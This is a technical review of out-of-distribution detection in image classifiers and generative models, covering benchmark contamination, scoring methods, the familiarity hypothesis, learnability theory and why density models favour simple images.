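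Some of the gap comes from how OpenOOD defines the groups. Zhang, Yang and colleagues considered it hard to define "near" and "far" by meaning when the 1,000 known categories are so varied, so they grouped the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Far images are therefore easier than near ones partly by definition. For the smaller benchmarks they grouped images by content, and the pattern there is weaker. With the network trained on 100 categories of small images, the softmax score reached 80% on near images and 78% on far ones.

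### Errors in the tests

Many older test sets of "unknown" images contained known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the popular sets used with ImageNet-1k. A known object appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 2.5% of the plant images from iNaturalist. Some categories overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images the known object was incidental, like the zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

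These mistakes inflated the detectors' measured error rates. They also penalised better networks. One photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background, and ImageNet-1k has a category for oranges but not for flying foxes. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. Removing the contaminated images cut some error rates by more than half. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid the problem.

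SSB-hard remains in OpenOOD's near group, and 41.6% of its images are contaminated. A detector that treated those images like other known images and ranked all the rest perfectly would have an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard. OpenOOD's near-group scores are therefore hard to interpret.

Other practices did make detectors look better than they were. Some early papers tuned their methods on the same unknown images they used to report results, and some test sets had visible resizing artefacts that revealed which images were unknown. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured a subtler version of the problem. They fitted detectors with half of a set of unknown images and tested them on the other half, as researchers often do. Then they refitted the detectors with other sets of unknown images and tested them on that same half.

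A linear formula fitted to all the features scored 98.9% on ImageNet by the usual method but 91.7% when the test set was truly unfamiliar. On small images in a hundred categories, its result fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% achieved by a score that Lee and Kang had not fitted to any unknown images. The formula had mostly learned to recognise the test collection. Adjusting a single constant on the separate images that OpenOOD provides did not inflate results in this way, so ordinary use of the benchmark is probably sound in this respect.

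### Where the best methods stand

Shin and Kim tested 18 scores on ImageNet. The table shows AUROC for some of them on ResNet-50, an older design, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 89.6% | 68.3% | 83.5% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 62.4% | 79.0% |
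| Nearest neighbour | 68.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 92.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.7% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 93.3% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| Mahalanobis++ with PLUS | 78.2% | 95.5% | 81.1% | 92.3% |

OpenMax, which Shin and Kim did not include, reached 74.8% and 89.3% on ResNet-50 in the OpenOOD tests. ASH removes most of the activity in a late layer of the network before computing the energy score. It is the best existing method on ResNet-50 but is close to guessing on ViT-B/16. The maximum logit also works better than softmax on ResNet-50 and worse on ViT-B/16. An engineer therefore needs to know which network will be used before choosing a score.

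Shin and Kim designed their own addition, PLUS, for near images. For each category, it finds the 16 directions in feature space that the category's training images activate most strongly. When the network assigns a new image to a category, PLUS measures how unusual the image is along those directions, compared with other members of the category. Adding this measurement to an existing score, with half the weight, improved near detection for all 18 scores on all seven networks they tried.

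The best scores on the three main networks are now between 81% and 82% for near images and between 93% and 96% for far images. Progress on near images has been slow. In 2023, Zhang, Yang and colleagues already reported 82.2% for ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with distorted and blended images.

AUROC also makes the remaining errors look smaller than they are. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) rates an image by how much it would add to the diversity of the training features. With a third network, Swin-T, its score beat 11 others on average, but catching 95% of the unknown images in SSB-hard meant also flagging 70% of the known ones. The figure was 42% for NINCO and 15% for the iNaturalist plants.

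Bigger networks with broader training do better. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 96.7% on NINCO and 92.7% on SSB-hard. The SSB-hard result is weak evidence of novelty detection, because EVA02-L also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied SSB-hard's unknown categories. Only one of NINCO's 64 categories came from ImageNet-21k, so the NINCO result is more convincing. Image-text models don't have a clear lead on near images. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that the maximum logit of a large CLIP model scored 84.0% on NINCO and 92.2% on the plants.

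### Do better classifiers reject better?

Vaze and colleagues proposed training a better ordinary classifier as a simpler way to improve rejection. They measured the correlation between networks' accuracy on known categories and their AUROC for telling known categories from unknown ones. On the standard small benchmarks, it was 0.95. Across ImageNet networks of different designs, it was 0.88 when the unknown categories were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were less similar. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99.

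Vaze and colleagues suggest that calibration may explain why more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar images. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. More accurate classifiers should in theory also be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar image. Vaze and colleagues improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and less extreme target probabilities. With the maximum logit as the measure of familiarity, it matched or beat specialised methods and set new records on four of six benchmarks.

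Later results give less support to the idea that more accurate classifiers are better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. In the OpenOOD tests, two transformers were about 5 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 but no better at rejection. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy and rejection performance were positively correlated on small datasets but negatively correlated on large ones.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran the most controlled test of how a classifier's accuracy relates to its ability to reject unknown images. They took 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way, and tested them with 21 scores on eight sets of unknown images. Rejection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, rejection declined very slightly, with a correlation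 of −0.08.

The later decline seems to come from the training techniques that produce the highest accuracy. Some blend pairs of training images, which narrows the range of the features and makes the largest logits of known and unknown images overlap more. Scores that depend on strong activations, such as ASH, degrade most, while the nearest-neighbour score is more stable. Vaze and colleagues' finding therefore holds for weak classifiers, and for networks of one design with similar training, but an engineer who already has a good classifier can't expect further gains in accuracy to improve rejection.

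## Do these scores detect novelty or only a lack of the familiar?

A novelty score can rise because an image contains something the network has never encountered, or because the image lacks the features the network learned to look for. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that scores such as the maximum logit succeed mostly by detecting the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of new ones.

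Suppose a botanist records the measurements of three species of iris in a table, and a program learns from the two with long petals. The third species stands out because its petals are much shorter, and the table has a column for petal length whether or not it helps to distinguish the first two. A neural network has to learn its own features, and it learns the ones that help to tell its training categories apart.

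If a photograph of a tractor gives each feature in the network (feathers, fur and pointed ears) a value of 0.1, the largest logit is 0.25, for "cat", compared with 2.2 for the chicken. This low maximum logit correctly marks the tractor as novel, but no feature has responded to its wheels or engine.

### Evidence for the hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features, meaning those with a value above 1. They trained a network on six of the ten kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then tested it on all ten. Images from the six known categories activated about 10 features on average, while images from the other four activated only about 6.

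The missing features might have had more to do with backgrounds than with objects, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They trained a classifier on eight categories, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and sofas, as novel. They copied each photograph from the known categories, heavily blurring the object but keeping the background sharp. A feature whose value fell after the blurring had been responding to something present on the object, while one whose value rose had been responding to something being absent.

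A feature can also count for or against a category, depending on the sign of its weight, which gives four types. The table shows how much each type lowered the top logit of one novel image, compared with a typical known image of the category the network chose.

| The feature responds to | Its weight for the category | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Something present on the object | Positive | 6.23 |
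| Something absent from the object | Negative | 1.11 |
| Something present on the object | Negative | 0.13 |
| Something absent from the object | Positive | 0.05 |

The first row, where familiar features failed to appear, accounted for 83% of the reduction. If the score were detecting something new, the third row should be large, because it covers features that respond to the object and count against the category. This image had the highest novelty score, so it is an extreme case, but familiar features also accounted for nearly all the variation in score among the 857 novel images. In the novel images with the lowest scores, these features were more active than in a typical known image, so the detector missed those images.

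(Blurring leaves an object's outline intact, so the experiment may overlook features that respond only to outlines.)

### Three predictions

If the hypothesis is right, the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because a logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its own category. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same weighting for every category, so the few features that ought to be active for a dog can be outweighed by hundreds that have nothing to do with dogs. Dietterich and Guyer compared the two on five tests.

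| Known and novel categories | Maximum logit, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel | 88.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 novel | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 novel | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 novel (easier) | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 novel (harder) | 73.2% | 51.5% |

The prediction held every time, but all the networks were older convolutional designs. In Shin and Kim's later tests on the transformer ViT-B/16, the order was reversed. The hypothesis could still explain why the maximum logit works, but the advantage it predicts isn't general.

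A second prediction, tested with the blurred photographs, is that hiding a known object should make it look novel. With sharp photographs, a novel image scored higher than a known one 67.1% of the time. When the known objects were blurred, this fell to 54.0%, close to guessing. The prediction was correct, but blurring would probably have worsened any score that depends on seeing the object.

The third prediction is that training on additional categories should help, because it gives the network more specialised features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten novel categories from the 100 in CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the ten known categories and another on those ten plus the remaining 80, whose logits they ignored when calculating the score. With the extra categories, AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6% and the features became more specialised. Every feature in the first network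 was active on at least 20% of known images, while many in the second were active much less often.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Training on the 80 extra categories also lowers the logits for the ten known ones on images of anything else, much as outlier exposure does. That would improve detection regardless of what the score was measuring.

### Hidden objects and crowded scenes

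If the hypothesis is right, these scores should raise false alarms when a familiar object is mostly hidden, such as a dog behind a fence. They should also miss a novel object that appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all its usual features, the maximum logit is high, and the system accepts the image.

Dietterich and Guyer did not test the second case, but an example is the strong network that accepted a picture of a flying fox because it recognised the oranges in the background.

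Salehi, Apostolikas and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Normal*, tested novelty detectors that learn from normal images without category labels on photographs containing several objects. When a single category counted as normal, one of these detectors, Transformaly, had an AUROC of 94.9% on CIFAR-10, where each picture shows one thing, but 82.5% on Pascal VOC and 75.4% on COCO, whose photographs are busier. When many categories counted as normal, its AUROC was 85.5% on CIFAR-10, 54.1% on Pascal VOC and 46.0% on COCO, the last of which is worse than guessing. A detector that Salehi and colleagues designed for crowded scenes did better in this harder test, but still reached only 63.0% on Pascal VOC and 70.2% on COCO.

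These results show that clutter makes familiar objects hard to recognise. They do not measure how often a detector spots a novel object in a familiar scene, because the test counts an image as normal if it contains any normal object, even if it also contains a novel one. For example, the test would mark a detector correct if it ignored an unknown animal standing next to a dog.

Dietterich and Guyer suggest running an object detector first and then scoring each object separately. This should work if the detector draws a box around the novel object, but the tests of open-world detectors showed that it often doesn't. They also propose training a detector of generic "interesting image content". A region that this second detector marked as interesting but that activated few learned features would probably contain something new.

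Dietterich and Guyer compare the networks' limitation to a study published in 1970 by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, in which kittens saw only vertical or only horizontal black-and-white lines from two weeks to five months of age. When the researchers shook a rod held vertically, a cat raised among vertical lines ran to play with it, while a cat raised among horizontal lines ignored it. When they held the rod horizontally, the cats' responses reversed. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation present in their training data. The analogy is not evidence that they do, and a network trained on a thousand categories has been exposed to far more variety than the kittens were.

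### Later tests of the hypothesis

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes two of its experiments as completely in accordance with the hypothesis that these scores detect only a lack of the familiar. A network trained on handwritten digits had more trouble rejecting characters from other alphabets than rejecting noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had more trouble rejecting unfamiliar photographs when they were shrunk to fit than when they were cropped. Cropping breaks up the scene, so in both cases the images with more familiar content were harder to reject. But a detector of new features would also reject noise more easily than letters, so these results hardly distinguish the two explanations.

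Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) offer a more serious challenge in *COSTARR*, arguing that networks often do respond to unfamiliar content but that the last step of the calculation discards the response. Suppose the three-feature network also had a feature for wheels, needed for another category. Its weight for "chicken" would be close to zero, say 0.01. A toy chicken on wheels might give the wheel feature a value of 3.0, but this would add only 0.03 to the chicken logit, so the toy would look as familiar as a real chicken.

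Their score tries to recover this information:

1. Take the image's features, and make a second list by multiplying each feature by its weight for the predicted category.
2. Join the two lists and measure how similar the result is to the average for correctly classified training images of that category, using the cosine of the angle between them.
3. Rescale the similarity to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the largest logit, also rescaled.

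In one ImageNet category, the logit averaged 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network was most confident about. The new score averaged 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones, a proportionally much wider gap.

The score beat the maximum logit on all five networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues tried, but the discarded features may not be the reason. With the network Hiera-H and the unknown images of NINCO, the maximum logit reached 70.6% on a combined measure of naming and rejection, and the full score reached 81.2%. A version that used only the weighted features, in which the unfamiliar ones are already muted, reached 80.7%, so nearly all the gain there must have come from comparing the image with a typical member of its category. On ResNet-50, the weighted features alone did very badly, so the unweighted ones may matter more in some networks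 than in others.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also question whether novel images activate features more weakly. PostMax, an earlier method which had the best previous results on large tests, is based on the assumption that novel images activate features more strongly. Rabinowitz and colleagues found no consistent pattern in either direction across categories and networks. The counts of 10 and 6 features, which come from one small network, may therefore not hold for others.

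### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Dietterich and Guyer regard the maximum logit as a good detector with known weaknesses. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. A user wants to know whether an image comes from somewhere other than the training data. A distance score measures whether the image's features are unusual, and a score based on logits measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues argue that both scores answer a different question from the user's, and that no adjustment to them can fix this.

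Their simplest example is a network that recognised airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, which share the features, such as fur and legs, that separate cats from airplanes and trucks. The network's features for the two animals overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from known images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, about the same as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

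Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. They took networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the features of known images from those of unknown ones. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would never have the unknown images in advance. When the unknown categories were difficult, even the oracle could not cleanly separate known from unknown images that it had not been fitted to. Li and colleagues consider this remaining error irreducible for any score that uses the same features.

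"Irreducible" may be too strong, because the oracle draws a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of the images. The oracle can also overestimate how well the images can be separated, since Lee and Kang found that a linear formula fitted this way mostly learns to recognise the particular test collection.

In the second part of the experiment, Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of unknown images. This improved its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others. The network's features often contain the information needed to detect a novel object, but nobody can tell which directions to use without knowing what the object will be.

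Scores based on logits can also fail because a classifier can make an uncertain prediction about an ordinary image. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, all known categories, so there is no single correct label. When Li and colleagues compared such multi-label photographs with images of unknown categories, the AUROC was only about 60%. The reverse error was also common with the softmax score. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown images, a threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unknown ones.

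(One of their examples is weaker than it looks. They report that every score did little better than guessing on pictures of stripes, but some of those pictures show zebras, which are a known category in ImageNet-1k.)

### Would an "unknown" category help?

Adding an "unknown" category and training the network on examples of it does not necessarily solve the problem, because the network may learn only what those examples look like. Li and colleagues trained a network with two known categories, keyboards and porcupines, and an "unknown" category made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "unknown" category, because they look like cups, but failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

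Outlier exposure, a related remedy, improved the detection of most unfamiliar categories in Li and colleagues' tests, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on unusual versions of known categories by more than 10%. A network trained to be less confident about odd images will also be less confident about a blurred photograph of a dog.

Other researchers use groups of networks, or a range of plausible weights for one network, and treat disagreement between the predictions as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues reply that this disagreement measures how well the training data determines the weights. As images of airplanes, dogs and trucks are added to the training data, the plausible networks agree more, even on images of objects absent from that data. In their experiment, more training data made detection worse.

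### Replies from broader training

The best reply is that a three-category classifier is an extreme case. A network that also has to recognise dogs, wolves and foxes needs features that separate them from cats, and these features are likely to help with other unfamiliar animals too. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra categories supports this, and Li and colleagues agree that broad training usually helps.

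In Li and colleagues' tests, which used the maximum logit and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 80.4% of a difficult set of images from unknown ImageNet categories. The largest DINOv2 model, first trained on an enormous collection of unlabelled images, wrongly accepted 44.8%. The oracle's error for that model was still above 5%, which Li and colleagues present as a limit that even internet-scale training has not removed. But this result also means that the features separate most known images from unknown ones, and that a large part of the remaining problem is choosing what to look for. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results support this, since image-text models rejected most of the difficult photographs once they had the right names.

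Broad features also have a weakness. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, can accept images that any person would reject at once. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, models trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

Their explanation uses information theory. Suppose that an image consists of class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is, and that the two are independent. Training looks for a representation *z* that minimises

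*I*(*x*; *z*) − β *I*(*z*; *y*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another, *x* is the image, *y* is the label and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises keeping information about the image, and the second rewards keeping information about the label. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to predict the diagnosis. Keeping that fact increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best representation drops it. The network then can't tell that a handwritten digit isn't an X-ray.

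Real networks do not compress their inputs this thoroughly, so the theorem describes a limit that they approach to varying degrees. The experimental results fit the theorem reasonably well. The table gives average results for two detectors on unknown images of a different kind from the training data and on images from new categories of the same kind.

| Features | Different kind of image wrongly accepted | New category of the same kind wrongly accepted |
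|---|---|---|
| Broad training, then further training on the single kind of image | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Broad training only, with a nearest-neighbour score | 0.9% | 79.7% |

Broad features alone work very well for rejecting a digit among X-rays but poorly for detecting an unfamiliar disease. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore first reject images of the wrong kind with a nearest-neighbour test on the broad features, then search the rest for new categories with a score based on the specialised features.

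*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail in the opposite situation, where a network learns its features from a task unrelated to the labels that define the known categories. For example, a network that learned only to identify background colour would be no use for spotting a new species of bird if background colour had no connection with species.

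### When is novelty detection learnable?

Theorists have asked whether any method could learn to detect novelty from known images alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a "domain" as a pair of distributions, one for known images and one for unknown images. Under this definition, detection is learnable for a set of domains if some method, given enough known images, gets as close as you like to the lowest possible error in every domain in the set.

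When known and unknown images can look the same, the best rule for rejecting images can depend on how common the unknown ones are. Suppose that 10% of known images and 50% of unknown images are too blurred to make out. If 10 images in 1,000 are unknown, the blurred images are 99 known and 5 unknown, so a detector should accept them. If 500 are unknown, the blurred images are 50 known and 250 unknown, so it should reject them. The training images are the same in both cases, so no rule learned from them can be the best in both.

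Fang and colleagues proved that detection isn't guaranteed to be learnable even if known and unknown images never look the same. This result applies when the number of possible images is unlimited and the method chooses from a limited family of rules, as ordinary neural networks do. They also proved that detection is learnable if the number of possible images is finite and the family of rules is rich enough. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but for colour images 200 pixels square it has about 289,000 digits, so the second result offers little reassurance.

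Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed any detection rule and let the number of training images needed vary between domains. They still found that keeping known and unknown images separate was not enough to make detection learnable. Any finite set of training images is consistent with infinitely many domains, and a new image that is known in one may be unknown in another. The table shows which further assumptions help.

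| Assumption, besides no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Known and unknown images are at least a fixed distance apart | Yes |
| The density of known images, or of unknown images, changes smoothly | Yes |
| Known images occupy a region without dents | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Known images occupy a region without dents and have a density over it | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every domain |

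The easiest case to follow is one where every unknown image is more than a fixed distance τ from every known one. Anything within τ of a training image must then be known, so the detector accepts those images and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unknown image, and as the training set grows, it comes to accept nearly all the known ones. This rule is very close to the nearest-neighbour score.

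It can take a great many examples, though. If the known images fill a region ten times as wide as τ in every direction, the region contains 10 cells of width τ for one feature, 100 for two, and 10³⁸⁴ for a network with 384. Real images don't fill feature space so evenly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst case lacks.

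When there is only one known category, the task amounts to learning a concept from positive examples alone. Natarajan began the theoretical study of this problem in 1987, and *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) disproved one of his conjectures.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a proof that, under mild conditions, any method that reduces an image to a single score has blind spots. One can be constructed by grouping all images by score, then changing how common the images are within each group while keeping each group's total size the same. The new collection differs from the original, but its scores have exactly the same distribution. The proof doesn't show that a camera would ever encounter such a collection.

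The theory fits the practical results fairly well. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style, and current scores do work much better on far images than on near ones. They also conclude that no single method will work everywhere. Whether there is a gap between known and unknown images depends on the network's features as well as the images. Dogs and cats look different to a person, but their features were almost the same in the network that had learned only airplanes, cats and trucks.

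## How do detectors learn from normal images alone?

A bottling plant can photograph thousands of intact bottles in a day, but it may need months to collect enough broken ones to train a classifier. Even then, the next break may look different from all of them. Inspection systems therefore usually learn from normal images alone and flag whatever differs from them. They can't use a classifier's logits, because a classifier needs at least two categories and intact bottles provide only one.

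### Probability as a novelty score

Some detectors estimate how probable each image is. A generative model uses the training images to learn a density *p*(*x*), which is the probability per unit of volume around an image *x*. The novelty score is −log *p*(*x*), so improbable images score high. Christopher Bishop proposed checking a neural network's inputs this way in 1994.

Models calculate density in different ways. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities together. A flow, such as Glow, turns the image by reversible steps into an equally long list of numbers *z* = *f*(*x*), which should look like random draws from a bell curve. The image's density is then

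log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|,

where the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this score can fail badly. They trained Glow on one collection of images and tested it on another. The table gives the average score in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model uses to encode each number in the image. Fewer bits mean that the model assigns the image a higher probability.

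| Training images | New images of the same kinds | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. The model assigned images of house numbers, which were not in its training data, roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability it assigned to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

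PixelCNN and a third type of model, the variational autoencoder, made the same mistake, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not help. Images of a single flat colour got the best score of all, 0.59 bits. In the reverse test, a model trained on house numbers correctly rated CIFAR-10 photographs as less probable. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it rates them as more probable.

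### Why simple images look probable

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that pixel values in images of house numbers have nearly the same average as those in CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, they calculated that images with less variation should get a higher density whatever weights the network learns. They call the calculation a crude approximation, but they used it to predict correctly that making any image greyer would raise its density.

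This doesn't explain why the model never generates the images it scores highest. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the reason is the difference between density and total probability. For example, suppose each pixel in a 100-pixel image is white with a probability of 75% and black otherwise.

| Kind of image | Probability of each one | How many there are | Total probability |
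|---|---|---|---|
| All white | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 75 white pixels and 25 black | 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 9% |

The all-white image is the most probable image, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular image with 75 white pixels. But a random draw produces it about once in 3 trillion tries, while about 95% of draws have between 67 and 83 white pixels. Images like these form the typical set, which holds nearly all the probability.

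The effect is much larger for real images. Suppose a model draws sets of 3,072 numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every number is zero, but a typical set lies about 55.4 (√3,072) from that point, and 95% of sets lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from it. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at the typical distance, yet a set will practically never land near the centre.

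Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed flagging images whose density is unusually high or low. Their score for a single image is |−log *p*(*x*) − *H*|, where *H* is the average of −log *p* over the training images. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, *H* was 3.39 bits per dimension. Images of house numbers averaged 2.39, which is 1.00 below *H*, while new CIFAR-10 photographs differed from *H* by only 0.08 on average. The score misses unfamiliar images that have an ordinary density.

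In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) traced the failure to the complexity of the images. They simplified random noise in steps, averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels until a single colour remained. As the images became simpler, their density under Glow rose. The researchers then measured the complexity of ordinary images by compressed file size. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log density was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the model did.

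Their remedy is to subtract the image's compressed size, in bits per dimension, from the model's score. An image of a house number needs few bits by both measures, so the effect of its simplicity largely cancels out. With Glow, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. For photographs of a hundred other kinds of thing, which are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose only from 58.2% to 73.6%.

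### Is the model wrong?

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the explanation based on typical sets. That explanation assumes that house numbers have a high density in the true distribution of photographs like those in CIFAR-10, so anyone who collected enough of these photographs would eventually get a house number. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible because the photographs show animals and vehicles, though they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

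They also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. In the 100-pixel example, which is based on one of theirs, you could remove one image with 75 white pixels from the typical set and add the all-white image. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, but the all-white image would count as normal and the removed one as novel.

Zhang and colleagues instead blame small errors in the model. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally probable photographs, and 10,000 house numbers that should have a probability of zero. A model mistakenly gives 1% of its probability to the house numbers, split evenly among them. Each house number has a probability of 1% / 10,000, or 10⁻⁶, and each photograph 99% / 1,000,000, or 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every house number is now more probable than every photograph, although only 1 in 100 generated images would be a house number.

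If there were only 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% of the probability from the photographs to them would make each house number about as likely as each photograph. The average log probability of the photographs would fall from −13.8155 to −13.8156, which training would hardly penalise. Textured images probably outnumber simple ones, because far more combinations of pixels produce a textured picture than a smooth one. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) makes a similar argument. Simple images can vary in only a few independent ways, so the region around them may contain almost no probability even where the density is high. A detector that estimated both the density and the number of independent ways an image can vary did much better than one that used density alone.

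A recent experiment supports the view that the cause lies in the model. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, trained Glow and iGPT, an autoregressive model, on a single complicated photograph from CIFAR-10. Both models still assigned higher probabilities to simple images. Their rankings of the test images had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with those of the same models trained on the whole collection. A model can't learn from one complicated photograph that simple images are common, so the bias must come largely from the networks and how they learn. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why networks have it.

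### Have diffusion models changed this?

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, generate far more convincing images than Glow, but their densities have the same fault. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and found that it still assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested a model trained by flow matching, a closely related technique. Using its density to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers gave an AUROC of 10.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

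Bomatter and colleagues obtained better results by running the model backwards to turn each image into noise, then examining the noise. A normal image should become 3,072 numbers that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other. Their novelty score is high if the numbers don't follow the curve or are related to each other. The table compares this score with the density and the typicality score for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

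| Unfamiliar images | Density | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 10.5% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| Faces | 49.6% | 42.1% | 67.1% |

The result for faces is still poor. The noise test also raises false alarms for ordinary photographs with large areas of plain background, because the model can't turn these into proper noise. The comparison with faces required care because they come from a higher-resolution collection, and enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to match would have made them blurry and easy to tell apart. An earlier diffusion-based detector had an AUROC of 99.9% on this comparison when the researchers enlarged the small images, and 50.2% when they shrank the large ones.

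Ding and colleagues also estimated density, but of features instead of pixels. They passed ImageNet photographs through a network already trained on other images, then trained a small diffusion model on the resulting features. With features from DINOv2, the diffusion model's AUROC averaged 93.2% across four sets of unfamiliar images, and the much simpler nearest-neighbour score reached 93.1%. With features from another network, MAE, the diffusion model reached only 63.8%. The choice of features therefore mattered much more than the method of estimating density. Most factory inspection methods now also start from pretrained features.

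### Reconstruction

The machine vision company MVTec publishes MVTec AD, the standard test for factory inspection. It covers ten kinds of object and five textures. The training images show no defects, and every defect in the test images is marked pixel by pixel. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey, counts 5,354 images and 73 types of defect. Most are structural anomalies, such as scratches, dents and contamination.

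Before pretrained features became common, many inspection systems used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The network trains only on normal images, so in principle it can rebuild a normal bottle but not a crack. The squared difference between the original and rebuilt images at each pixel shows where the defect is.

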